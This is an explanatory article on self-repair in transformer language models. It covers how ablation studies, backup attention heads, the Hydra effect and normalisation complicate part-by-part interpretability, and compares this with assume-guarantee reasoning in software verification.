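# Self-repair and context-dependent roles of network components as obstacles to local reasoning

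## Network components, ablation and assume-guarantee reasoning

Self-repair happens in language models, the neural networks that predict text one piece at a time. When a researcher removes one part of the network, parts that come later in the computation often change what they contribute, which makes up some of the loss. Researchers study self-repair in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained network computes its answers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compared the field's work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

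Engineers understand a large program one routine at a time. They write down what each routine does, then rely on that description instead of the code. This is local reasoning: establishing facts about a whole system from facts about its parts, each checked without looking inside the others. If language models allowed local reasoning, people could explain a very large network in pieces, and perhaps even prove things about it. Self-repair, in which parts of a network respond to the removal of other parts, puts that in doubt. So do polysemantic heads, which perform several unrelated functions depending on context. Whether anyone can understand such a network part by part depends on what counts as a part, how one removes it, and what kind of fact about the network one hopes to establish.

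### The forward pass of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. One run of this computation is called a forward pass. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, use the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should be continued with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, and prompts of this kind recur throughout this literature.

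The pass begins by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. This embedding has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Every token position then carries a running vector of that length from the first layer to the last. That running vector is the residual stream. Layers come in two kinds, attention layers and MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron"), and each adds its output to the stream. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, who studied a model with 7 billion parameters at Google DeepMind, write the stream after the l-th pair of layers as

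z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l),

where a(l) is the output of the attention layer and m(l) that of the MLP layer. No layer overwrites the stream. A layer can only add to it, though what it adds may be the negative of something already there, which cancels it.

An attention layer consists of several parallel heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head uses the stream to compute a weight for that position and every earlier one. It multiplies the stream at those positions by a matrix, takes the weighted sum, multiplies that by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In the example, a head working at the final "to" might put most of its weight on "Mary" and add a vector that raises the score of that name. Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads in a layer contribute independently, so the layer's output is the sum of theirs. An MLP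 layer works on each position separately through its neurons, each of which computes one number from the stream and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number.

After the last layer, a final normalisation divides the vector by a measure of its overall size and rescales the entries by learned constants. An "unembedding" matrix then turns the result into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities, so researchers either subtract the average logit first or, as Gupta and colleagues do, look at the difference between two logits, here those of "Mary" and "John".

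Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use "component" for anything that adds its output to the residual stream, such as an attention head, a whole attention layer, an MLP layer or a single neuron.

Components communicate only through the residual stream, which they all share. At each position, a head in layer 20 receives a single vector, the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all components in layers 1 to 19. Which component contributed which part cannot be identified from the sum alone. Heads can partly avoid interfering with each other, because each reads and writes through a comparatively small set of directions, often 64 or 128, and two heads can use sets that do not overlap. Elhage and colleagues nevertheless expected the stream's dimensions to be in very high demand. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has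 dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one. Removing one component changes the input to every later component that reads any of the directions it wrote to.

### Removing a component

Ablating a component means replacing its output during a forward pass and letting the rest of the pass continue. The choice of replacement matters a good deal.

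Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. It is the simplest choice and the hardest to defend because, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, zero has no special meaning for a component's output. If a head adds nearly the same vector on every prompt, the later layers were trained with that vector always present, and zeroing the head removes it along with whatever the head does for the task being studied. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over some set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on a different prompt. Both remove only the information that varies across the prompts, which keeps the network closer to its usual states. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers them for that reason.

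Resample ablation therefore removes different information depending on which prompt supplies the replacement output. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". If the replacement output comes from "The Louvre is in", the ablation disturbs only those parts of the computation that depend on which landmark the prompt names. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so a component that handles the language or the request for a location is unaffected and looks unimportant. If the replacement comes from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, the landmark is the same, and the ablation disturbs the parts that depend on the language.

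A single replacement can also give a misleading result by chance. McGrath and colleagues used replacements from 15 other prompts for each ablation. The ablated layer's contribution to the right answer fell to about zero on average, but it varied substantially between replacements.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) treat all three methods as different amounts of one intervention. They take two prompts with opposite answers and place a component's possible outputs on a scale, where +1 is its normal output, −1 is its output on the opposite prompt and 0 is the midpoint. The positions of zero ablation and mean ablation on this scale depend on the data and vary from prompt to prompt, so two studies that ablated the same head may have removed quite different amounts of its signal. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) draws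 on several earlier studies to warn that the measure of success and the set of reference prompts can also change the result.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

There are two standard measures of how much a component matters to a logit, and self-repair is the gap between them.

The total effect is the change in the logit when one alters the component and allows everything after it to respond. Ablation measures this. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the logit with all other components held as they were. No ablation is necessary to find it. The final residual stream is a sum of component outputs, and the unembedding matrix acts on each term of a sum separately. The final normalisation spoils this slightly, because its divisor depends on the whole vector, but one can hold the divisor at the value it had in the intact run. Apart from a constant, the logit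 of "Mary" then splits into one term per component:

logit(Mary) = Σ (output of component i) · w(Mary),

where w(Mary) is the direction in the stream that raises the score of "Mary", with the normalisation folded in, and the dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up. Each term is one component's direct effect. A researcher can read them all off an ordinary forward pass.

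Only a component that writes at the final position can have a direct effect. A head that marks the second "John" as a repeated name writes several tokens earlier, so it affects the output only indirectly, when another head carries its result forward. In the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while the effect of ablating the very last layers was almost entirely direct.

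McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a component takes away its own contribution and may also damage later components that use its output. The result is partly due to what they named the Hydra effect, in which a later attention layer contributes more after an earlier one is ablated.

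Rushing and Nanda turned the discrepancy into a number for single heads:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE.

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit when they ablate the head, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token. They replace its output with its output on unrelated text, which contributes almost nothing to this answer, so ΔDE is roughly −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, meaning that later parts of the network have made up 0.3 of the 0.5 logits. The remaining rows of the table below apply the same formula to other figures.

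| Change in the head's direct effect | Change in the logit | Self-repair | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Later parts made up most of the loss |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | No net response |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection: the prediction improved |
| −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 | Later parts did worse without the head |
| +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | Compensation for the loss of a head that had lowered the correct score |

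A negative value means compensation in the last row but breakage in the row above it. Rushing and Nanda do not call the breakage self-repair.

The word "repair" also suggests more than the subtraction measures, which is the net effect of everything that changed after the head, including the divisor in the final normalisation. The result is the same 0.3 whether a later head added more to the correct answer or a later neuron suppressed that answer less. A head can also be altered without being removed and still produce a positive value. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M, a small open model, to 4-bit precision and left the heads running. The heads' direct contribution to the Mary–John difference fell by 1.70 logits, but the output difference fell by only 0.54, so changes elsewhere made up 1.16 logits. They used a deliberately poor rounding method, so the result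 demonstrates compensation more than it predicts what would happen in carefully compressed commercial models.

A toy case from Heimersheim and Nanda shows how testing components one at a time can mislead. Suppose a network produces the right output if either component A or component B supplies the answer. Ablating only one of them changes nothing, because the other still supplies the answer, so someone who tests each separately concludes that neither matters, although removing both destroys the behaviour. If the network instead needed both A and B, ablating either one would show the full loss. A computes the same thing in both networks, so the effect of ablating it depends on the rest of the network as well as on A. Ahmad and colleagues accordingly warn that ablation can understate a component's importance and misattribute what the component did.

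### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Software components also depend on their surroundings, and computer scientists have a formal method for handling this, called assume-guarantee reasoning. As Capucci and Myers (2026) explain in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, a component will very rarely meet its specification in every possible environment, so checking it requires assuming some conditions on its surroundings. The method is to write down those conditions and check them separately.

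The basic statement is a triple, ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, in which M is a component, A an assumption and P a property. Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Modular Verification*, count it as true when P holds in every system that contains M and meets assumption A. Such a statement is an assume-guarantee specification, or contract. The simplest rule for combining contracts involves two components:

1. ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩: under assumption A, M1 guarantees P.
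2. ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩: M2 guarantees A, with no assumption of its own.
3. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M1 ∥ M2 ⟨P⟩: M1 and M2 running together guarantee P.

Suppose M1 is a square-root routine. Its contract assumes that its input x is non-negative, and guarantees that it returns a non-negative number whose square equals x up to a tiny rounding error. M2 computes the distance between two points on a map by passing the sum of the squared coordinate differences to M1. One can establish the first line by studying M1's code for an arbitrary non-negative x, without considering M2. The second line holds because a sum of two squares cannot be negative, regardless of how M1 computes roots. The third line is the conclusion that every root this program computes is correct.

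The rule is sound because M2 guarantees A in any surroundings, including when it runs with M1, so the combined system satisfies A. By the rule's first line, any system that contains M1 and satisfies A also satisfies P.

If a programmer replaces the routine's algorithm with a faster one, only the first line needs a new proof. If a second caller solves quadratic equations and passes b² − 4ac, which can be negative, the second line fails for that caller. The fault is in the caller. The routine's contract still holds, because it doesn't cover negative numbers.

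In *Development Methods for Computer Programs Including a Notion of Interference* (1981), Jones made such assumptions part of the specification for programs that run in parallel and change each other's data. His *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983) sets out the method, with a "rely-condition" for what a program may assume and a "guarantee-condition" for what it must ensure for the others. Grumberg and Long credit the triple to Amir Pnueli, whose paper on the subject is *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs* (1985).

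Verification needs something like contracts because a combined system can have as many states as the product of its parts' state counts. Ten components with a thousand states each can have 10³⁰ states between them, far too many to list. With contracts, each component can be checked against a short description of the others, and the work grows more nearly with the sum of the state counts than with their product. Jones also stressed that once one stage of development is complete, the next can proceed solely from the specifications it inherits, without a final test that might expose a wrong assumption people have already built on. He thought this essential for large problems. Earlier methods for parallel programs proved each component correct by itself and then checked that the proofs did not interfere, but that check required the whole program.

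To use the rule, someone has to find a suitable assumption. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013), in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification*, say it must be strong enough for M1 to satisfy P, no stronger than necessary, and much smaller than M2. "x is at least 1" would also give the square-root routine a true contract, but it is stronger than necessary because it excludes callers that could safely pass 0.5. An assumption that works always exists in principle, since A can be a complete description of M2, and the rule then applies whenever its conclusion is true. But checking M1 then requires considering all of M2, so this saves no work.

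Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, write contracts of this kind for systems such as a self-driving car, treating an entire neural network as one component. If the components are instead the heads and neurons within a network, the residual stream resembles the shared data of Jones's parallel programs more than a call from one routine to another, because every component reads and changes it. A network is easier in one respect, because later components never influence earlier ones within a single forward pass. This rules out circular dependencies between components, which the simple rule does not cover.

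Under assume-guarantee reasoning, a component whose output changes when another is ablated has not necessarily violated its contract. A square-root routine returns 3 for 9 and 4 for 16, and both outputs meet its specification. Likewise, if ablating an early head changes a later head's output, the later head has received a different input. The later head violates its contract if the new input satisfies the assumption but the guarantee fails. A less visible problem arises if the only assumption strong enough to support the guarantee amounts to a description of every earlier component.

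## How compensation for removed components was found and measured

Researchers first came across self-repair in 2022, while working out how a small language model completes sentences about Mary and John. Two later studies looked for it more widely. One removed whole layers while a larger model completed factual statements, and the other removed single attention heads while several models processed ordinary text.

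### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, wanted to explain from input to output how a real model performs a natural task. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They chose indirect object identification as the task partly because a simple algorithm solves it: find all the names in the sentence, discard any that occur twice, and output the remaining one. They built prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. Across 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

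The heads that write the answer were found by replacing the output of each of the 144 heads in turn, at the last position, with its output on a matching sentence containing three unrelated names. The other heads' outputs were held at their normal values, so they could not change in response. This nearly measures a head's direct effect, but the MLP layers' outputs could still change.

Only a few heads made much difference. Three of them, numbered 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 by layer and head, strongly raised the correct name's logit and gave that name 59% of their attention on average. To check that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues computed what each would write if it attended only to a given name. In more than 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the output raised most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these three heads name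 movers, and called two others, 10.7 and 11.10, negative name movers because they also attend to names but lower the names' logits.

The researchers traced back from the name movers to the heads that steer their attention and arrived at a circuit, a set of components that together produce the behaviour. The final version has 26 heads. While building it, they ablated all three known name movers at once to check whether they had missed any. They used mean ablation, with averages over three-name sentences from the same template, so the heads no longer carried the information about which name is correct. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads had made the three largest positive contributions.

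When they repeated the search in the damaged model, heads that had contributed little before were now writing the correct name. They selected the eight strongest that had no other role in the circuit and called them backup name movers, acknowledging that the cut-off was arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the repeated name, and one attends to that name's second occurrence. Both negative name movers also opposed the correct name less than before, and head 10.7 had even begun to support it. Some of the compensation therefore came from this weaker opposition rather than from new heads taking over.

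The word "backup" describes only what these heads do on this task. In more varied text, Rushing and Nanda found cases in which the backup heads also moved names.

When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the same three heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit difference fell by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%, so the 5% is not a fixed property of the model. Most of the behaviour survived in both experiments.

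The discovery led Wang and colleagues to change how they tested their circuit. One test is to ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the circuit still performs the task. Their 26-head circuit did reasonably well, keeping 87% of the full model's logit difference. But a smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the negative name movers, did at least as well, coming within 0.1 logits of the full model. Its weakness appeared only when they removed the same heads from both the smaller circuit and the full model. Because the full model still had its backup heads, it could often perform the task when the smaller circuit failed.

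They therefore added a requirement called completeness. Write C for the circuit, M for the whole model, K for any set of heads in the circuit, and F for the average logit difference. A circuit is complete if

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small for every choice of K. With 26 heads there are about 67 million choices, so they could only sample. Random sets gave small gaps, as did whole classes of heads such as the name movers. A search that built up K one head at a time, to make the gap as large as possible, found sets with a gap of up to 3.09 logits, 87% of the model's original score. Even with eight backups on the list, then, the circuit was a poor guide to what the model would do after some kinds of damage.

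Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. They did not know whether anything similar happened outside the one task and model they studied.

### The Hydra effect in a 7-billion-parameter model

McGrath and colleagues were trying to automate ablation studies, which led them to examine how a network's computations change under repeated ablation. They studied a 32-layer model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. This model also showed compensation, so dropout could not be the general explanation.

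The prompts came from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements for testing methods that edit a model's knowledge. Each of the 1,209 prompts gives a subject and a relation, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", for the model to complete, in this case with "baseball". The researchers measured the logit of whichever token the intact model ranked first. They removed one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, so heads in the same attention layer could not compensate for one another.

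They were initially puzzled that the total effect of ablating a layer was usually smaller than the layer's direct effect. The two measures also correlated poorly except in late layers, so no constant correction could account for the gap. To find its source, they recorded every layer's direct effect in the intact model, ablated one layer, and recorded all the direct effects again. Ablating a layer cannot change the layers before it, so any difference lies in the layers after it.

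In the first example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more to the answer than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. Many of the later MLP layers had been lowering the answer's logit, and they now lowered it less. Both changes push the logit back up.

A toy model in the same study shows how either kind of response can hide a component's direct effect completely. Let the output be

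y = x + f,

where x is one component's contribution, equal to u in the intact network, and f is what later components add. Suppose first that f is 0 while x is intact and becomes u when x is gone. The output is u in both cases, because a backup has stepped in. Now suppose instead that f is always −x. The output is 0 in both cases, because a later component cancels whatever the first one writes. Setting x to zero changes nothing in either network, although the direct effect of x is u in both. In the first network the answer survives the ablation. In the second, x had no net influence on the output to begin with.

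Chinchilla's layers do some of each, but neither completely. Cancellation between layers is also common in undamaged networks. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that layers partly reversed what the previous layer wrote in five of seven model families, though not in GPT-2.

McGrath and colleagues ablated every layer on every prompt. For each ablation, they added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers and called the sum the compensatory effect. Then, for each ablated attention layer, they fitted a straight line relating the size of the compensatory effect to the direct effect that the ablation had removed. The share of variance explained by the line indicates how well the removed direct effect predicts the compensation on a prompt, and the slope indicates how much of that direct effect the later layers make up.

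The line fit best at attention layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance across prompts. The share of the loss that the network restored is measured by the line's slope, which was below one for every layer after layer 13, so ablating those layers still did harm. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored roughly 70% of the lost logits. Removing a middle attention layer that had contributed 2 logits to "baseball" would therefore lower the final logit by about 0.6.

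The source of the compensation also changed with depth. When an early layer was ablated, later attention layers supplied a considerable part of the response. By layer 22, changes in the MLP layers predicted the compensation much better than changes in the attention layers did. When layer 23 was ablated, almost all of the response came from MLP layers that had been subtracting from the answer and now subtracted less. The Hydra effect is named for the image of one head growing after another is cut off, which fits the response of layer 20 to the loss of layer 18. The study's best-known figure, the 92% at layer 23, mostly reflects the weakening of a cancellation that was already there, so it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that later attention heads take over lost work.

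McGrath and colleagues did not know how common compensation is outside factual recall, which heads within a layer respond, or whether the same heads respond on different prompts.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda removed one head at a time and did not use a specific task. They ran models on The Pile, a large text collection used to train the Pythia models, and measured the logit of the token that actually came next. They generally used a million tokens for the Pythia and GPT-2 models and smaller samples for others, such as Llama-7B.

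A head has a noticeable effect on only a small share of tokens, so an average over all text mostly covers cases where there is nothing to repair. Rushing and Nanda therefore also looked at the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was largest. On those tokens they found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, across the model families and sizes they tested. They were surprised to find it even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. In that model the last attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so no component comes after these heads, and only the final normalisation can change when one is removed.

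The repair was usually partial, leaving a small but noticeable loss, and its amount varied a great deal between heads and even more between tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads, in layers 20 and 22, were clearly repaired on average, but individual tokens varied widely around that average. Another head in layer 20 had large direct effects on some tokens, but the size of the effect had no clear relation to what happened when they removed the head. On some tokens, later parts of the network added back more than the removed head had contributed, and the model predicted the next token better without that head.

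McGrath and colleagues had seen a weak relation between direct effects and ablation effects. Rushing and Nanda suspected that removing a whole layer was too drastic and that smaller ablations would give cleaner results, but the relation was still noisy when they removed single heads. They conclude that repair follows no simple rule, such as all late heads being 70% repaired.

Self-repair is hard to express as a percentage. If a head contributes 0.01 logits to a token and later components happen to change by 0.1, the repair is 1,000%, and a few such tokens can dominate an average. To estimate the share of self-repair due to normalisation, Rushing and Nanda kept only the tokens with the largest direct effects and limited each token's value to between 0 and 100%. They warn that both steps change the result, and that it should be taken more as a sign that the mechanism exists than as a precise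 measurement.

Comparing percentages between studies is even harder because, on the scale of Ahmad and colleagues, the studies used different amounts of ablation. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, McGrath and colleagues took replacement activations from other factual prompts, and Rushing and Nanda took them from arbitrary text.

Rushing and Nanda's formula covers only a head's direct effect on the next token, so it misses another kind of compensation. Many heads work mainly by passing information to other heads, and if something replaced that information, the formula would not separate the replacement from other changes. Rushing and Nanda mention informally that some of these heads do not seem to be repaired at all, including those that attend to the previous token and those that help continue a repeated sequence.

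Measurements on a narrow task are steadier and allow comparisons between models. Gupta and colleagues returned to indirect object identification with six Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model they zeroed heads that attend to the correct name and raise its logit, choosing how many to remove so that the models lost similar amounts of direct contribution. The table gives averages over 2,000 fresh prompts. The last column shows how much of the lost contribution the rest of the network made up.

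| Parameters | Direct contribution removed (logits) | Change in logit difference | Share made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | +0.07 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | +0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | +0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | −0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | −0.56 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | −0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models did slightly better at the task after the ablation. The larger ones lost more than half of what the heads had contributed. Gupta and colleagues found the same trend in a second family, OPT. The trend suggests that the near-perfect compensation in GPT-2 small is not typical of bigger networks, but it would be risky to extend it to the largest current models, since the biggest model here has 12 billion parameters and the task is a single template-based one. The 70% in Chinchilla, which is about the same size as the second-largest model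 in the table, doesn't contradict these results because it came from a different task and from removing whole layers.

### Ablation as a measure of importance

If a model does worse when a component is ablated, that suggests the component mattered. If the model does no worse, the component may still matter, because self-repair can compensate for its loss. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head that has a large direct effect, but whose removal changes nothing, is irrelevant or is important but compensated for.

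Confusion arises partly because "important" covers two questions: which components produced this answer in the intact network, and what the network would do if a component failed. The direct effect helps answer the first, at least for components that write to the output, and ablation answers the second. An ablation result can mislead when someone uses it to answer the first question. McGrath and colleagues add that the error may not be random, because the more important components may also be the ones whose loss a network withstands best. A ranking by ablation would then be least accurate near the top, where people most want to rely on it.

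Compensation matters for circuit discovery because many methods remove or alter components one at a time and keep those that change the output. Rushing and Nanda think most of this work remains valid, because finding a circuit requires deciding only whether each component belongs to it, not measuring the exact size of its effect. A few components also matter far more than the rest. Suppose a head contributes 2 logits and the network compensates for 70% of its removal. Ablation then measures an effect of 0.6 logits, which greatly understates the head's contribution but is still far above a typical head's 0.01, so the head is kept. McGrath and colleagues likewise expect automated ablation to remain somewhat informative because compensation is usually incomplete.

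The argument holds only if repair is incomplete where people look for circuits, and its authors concede that it may not be. On a narrow set of prompts, which is what circuit researchers mostly use, repair may be total or may overshoot, and components near the cut-off can fall on the wrong side of it if some are repaired more than others. In the three smaller Pythia models in the table, anyone who ablated the name-copying heads as a group and looked only at the output would have found no harm. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem because they held the other heads fixed when they identified their name movers. The argument is therefore a stronger defence of methods that stop later heads from responding than of plain ablation.

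It also covers only the yes-or-no question. Stating how much a head contributes, or guaranteeing that removing it will change the output by no more than a given amount, requires knowing the size of the effect, which varies widely from token to token on ordinary text.

More recently, Gong and colleagues tested how well standard importance scores, computed on the intact GPT-2 small, identify the eight known backup name movers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best of these scores reached 0.665. A method can therefore find the heads that perform a task in the intact model and still miss most of those that would take over after an ablation.

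The second comes from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025), which tries to correct for compensation and describes a form of self-repair inside a single attention head. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions that hold the same information. Lowering the first position's attention score shifts weight to the second, because the weights must add up to one, and the head's output stays the same. A method that tests one score at a time will therefore assign low importance to both positions.

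Edin and colleagues adjusted a standard circuit-finding method for this effect and for the response of the normalisation, and also fixed a form of double counting unrelated to repair. The adjusted method had the best results on the circuit-finding part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four models and includes indirect object identification. Correcting for self-repair should gain little if self-repair rarely changed which components a method selects. Some of the improvement may come from the double-counting fix, so the result doesn't refute Rushing and Nanda. But it suggests that uncorrected methods misclassify more than a few borderline components.

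## The parts of the network that compensate

Researchers have identified four changes that contribute to self-repair. The final normalisation may divide by a smaller number. MLP neurons that were cancelling part of the removed output may cancel less, and attention heads that were suppressing the predicted token may suppress it less. Other heads may contribute more, as in the Hydra effect.

### Normalisation

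The final normalisation divides by S, which is proportional to the length of the residual stream vector. Rushing and Nanda show how a change in S can compensate for the loss of a head. They take the simplest case, a last-layer head in a model with parallel layers, such as Pythia-1B, where only the normalisation comes after the head.

Let r be the final stream and u the direction that raises the correct token's score. In the intact run, the token's logit is r · u / S. Ablating the head changes the stream by some vector d and the divisor to S′, so the new logit is

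(r + d) · u / S′ = (S/S′) × (logit + ΔDE).

Here ΔDE is d · u / S, because direct effects use the intact run's divisor. Subtracting the original logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

If the divisor stays the same, the logit changes by exactly ΔDE and there is no self-repair. A smaller divisor scales up the other components' contributions to the logit. Self-repair, defined as Δlogit − ΔDE, then equals (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE), where S is the original divisor and S′ is the new one.

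A small change in the divisor can offset much of the loss from removing a head. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Without the head, the logit is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69. It falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale makes up 38% of the loss.

This amplification multiplies every logit by the same factor, which widens all the gaps between tokens. If the remaining components favour a wrong token, that token gains just as the correct one would.

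Rushing and Nanda suggest that when a head strongly supports the correct token, other components probably do too, so the head's output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing that output therefore shortens the stream vector, and replacing it with the head's output on unrelated text is unlikely to restore the length. They checked this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another last-layer head in the same model, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. Only the divisor could have caused this, since nothing else comes after the head.

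Whether the divisor's response to removing a head counts as compensation depends partly on how one defines the direct effect. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the usual calculation, which keeps the intact run's divisor, with one that subtracts a head's output from the final stream and recomputes the divisor. In GPT-2 small, the two differed by about 49% of the average size of the effect. The second calculation includes the divisor's response in the direct effect. For a last-layer head in a parallel model, it gives the same result as zero ablation, so there is no difference left to attribute to self-repair.

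Baroni and colleagues also replaced each normalisation in the GPT-2 models with a fixed scaling, one at a time, and retrained briefly after each step. The resulting models predicted text only slightly worse, and the two calculations agreed exactly. These models cannot self-repair through normalisation, although they could still do so in other ways.

### Two estimates of the share due to normalisation

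To measure how much normalisation contributes to self-repair in general, Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, then attributed the remaining self-repair to the normalisation divisor. On the tokens where each head mattered most, normalisation compensated for around 30% of the head's direct effect, on average across many layers.

That is a share of what the head had contributed, although the paper elsewhere describes it as a share of the self-repair. If a head contributed 1 logit and the network made up 0.5, of which normalisation supplied 0.3, normalisation accounts for 30% of the direct effect but 60% of the repair. The average is also hard to interpret because each token's value is capped at 100%. Rushing and Nanda point out that an average of 30% could partly mean that normalisation more than replaced the head's contribution on 30%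 of tokens, rather than that it typically replaced 30% of that contribution.

Ahmad and colleagues found a much smaller number, at most 4.5%, in an experiment that differs in almost every respect. They asked models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for about half of the verdict. They shifted those neurons' activations towards, or well past, their values on a matching statement with the opposite truth value. Then they measured how much a later neuron's contribution changed.

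On true statements, one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B normally lowered the correct verdict's lead by 2.86 logits. Under the strongest intervention, it raised that lead by 4.08 logits, a change of 6.94. The residual stream had also grown, so normalisation scaled every contribution down by 11%. That alone would have shrunk the neuron's negative contribution by about 0.31 logits, which is 4.5% of the change. In half of the tabulated cases, normalisation would have pushed the neuron's contribution in the opposite direction from the observed change. It could never have made a negative contribution positive, because the scaling factor is always positive.

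The two figures are compatible because they are fractions of different quantities. Rushing and Nanda compare the divisor's effect on the whole logit with the contribution of one removed head. Ahmad and colleagues compare its effect on one later neuron with the total change in that neuron. A 2% amplification barely changes a single neuron's contribution, but it applies to every contribution at once. For a logit of 10, it adds 0.2, which is a substantial part of what one head contributes.

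The interventions also differ. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, but replacing a neuron's activation with an opposite or exaggerated value adds something different to the stream and can lengthen it. Ahmad and colleagues say their bound doesn't transfer to deletion, where normalisation has a real effect that experimenters need to control for.

One can control for normalisation by recording its divisors in the intact run and reusing them after the ablation. Gong and colleagues did this throughout GPT-2 small while removing the name movers. The known backup heads became easier to detect, with the score for picking them out rising from 0.941 to 0.983, where 1 is perfect. They would have become harder to detect if normalisation had produced them. Normalisation can therefore account for some of the logit recovery after an ablation, but it doesn't explain why particular heads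 change what they do.

### Neurons that cancel less

Erasure means that a later component cancels part of what an earlier one wrote. In Rushing and Nanda's example, an early component adds x to a token's logit and a later one then adds −0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. If the early component is ablated, the later one has nothing to cancel and no longer adds its −0.7x. The logit therefore falls by only 0.3x, although the early component's direct effect was x. The 0.7x difference is self-repair, and it is called anti-erasure when it occurs because a cancellation has stopped.

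Self-repair requires the later component to respond to the earlier one. Suppose instead that a third component, further upstream, causes the earlier one to write x and the later one to write −0.7x. Every output in the intact network is the same as before, so direct effects measured there cannot distinguish the two networks. But ablating the earlier component now leaves the −0.7x in place, so the logit falls by the full x and there is no repair.

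A single neuron can compensate for the loss of an attention head. If the neuron's input weights detect what the head wrote to the residual stream in support of a token, and its output lowers that token's score, the neuron partly cancels the head's effect. When the head is removed, the neuron activates less and subtracts less from the score.

McGrath and colleagues observed this kind of response in whole MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda looked inside the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M while ablating a head just before it. They selected the tokens where the layer compensated most and, on each, the neuron that compensated most. On most of these tokens, that neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. Yet the layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit, so its total effect alone would not have revealed the erasure inside it.

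A few neurons provide much of the compensation. Rushing and Nanda examined an MLP layer in Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons. When they ablated L30H8, a head in the second-to-last layer, the neuron that compensated most replaced at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases where that effect was largest.

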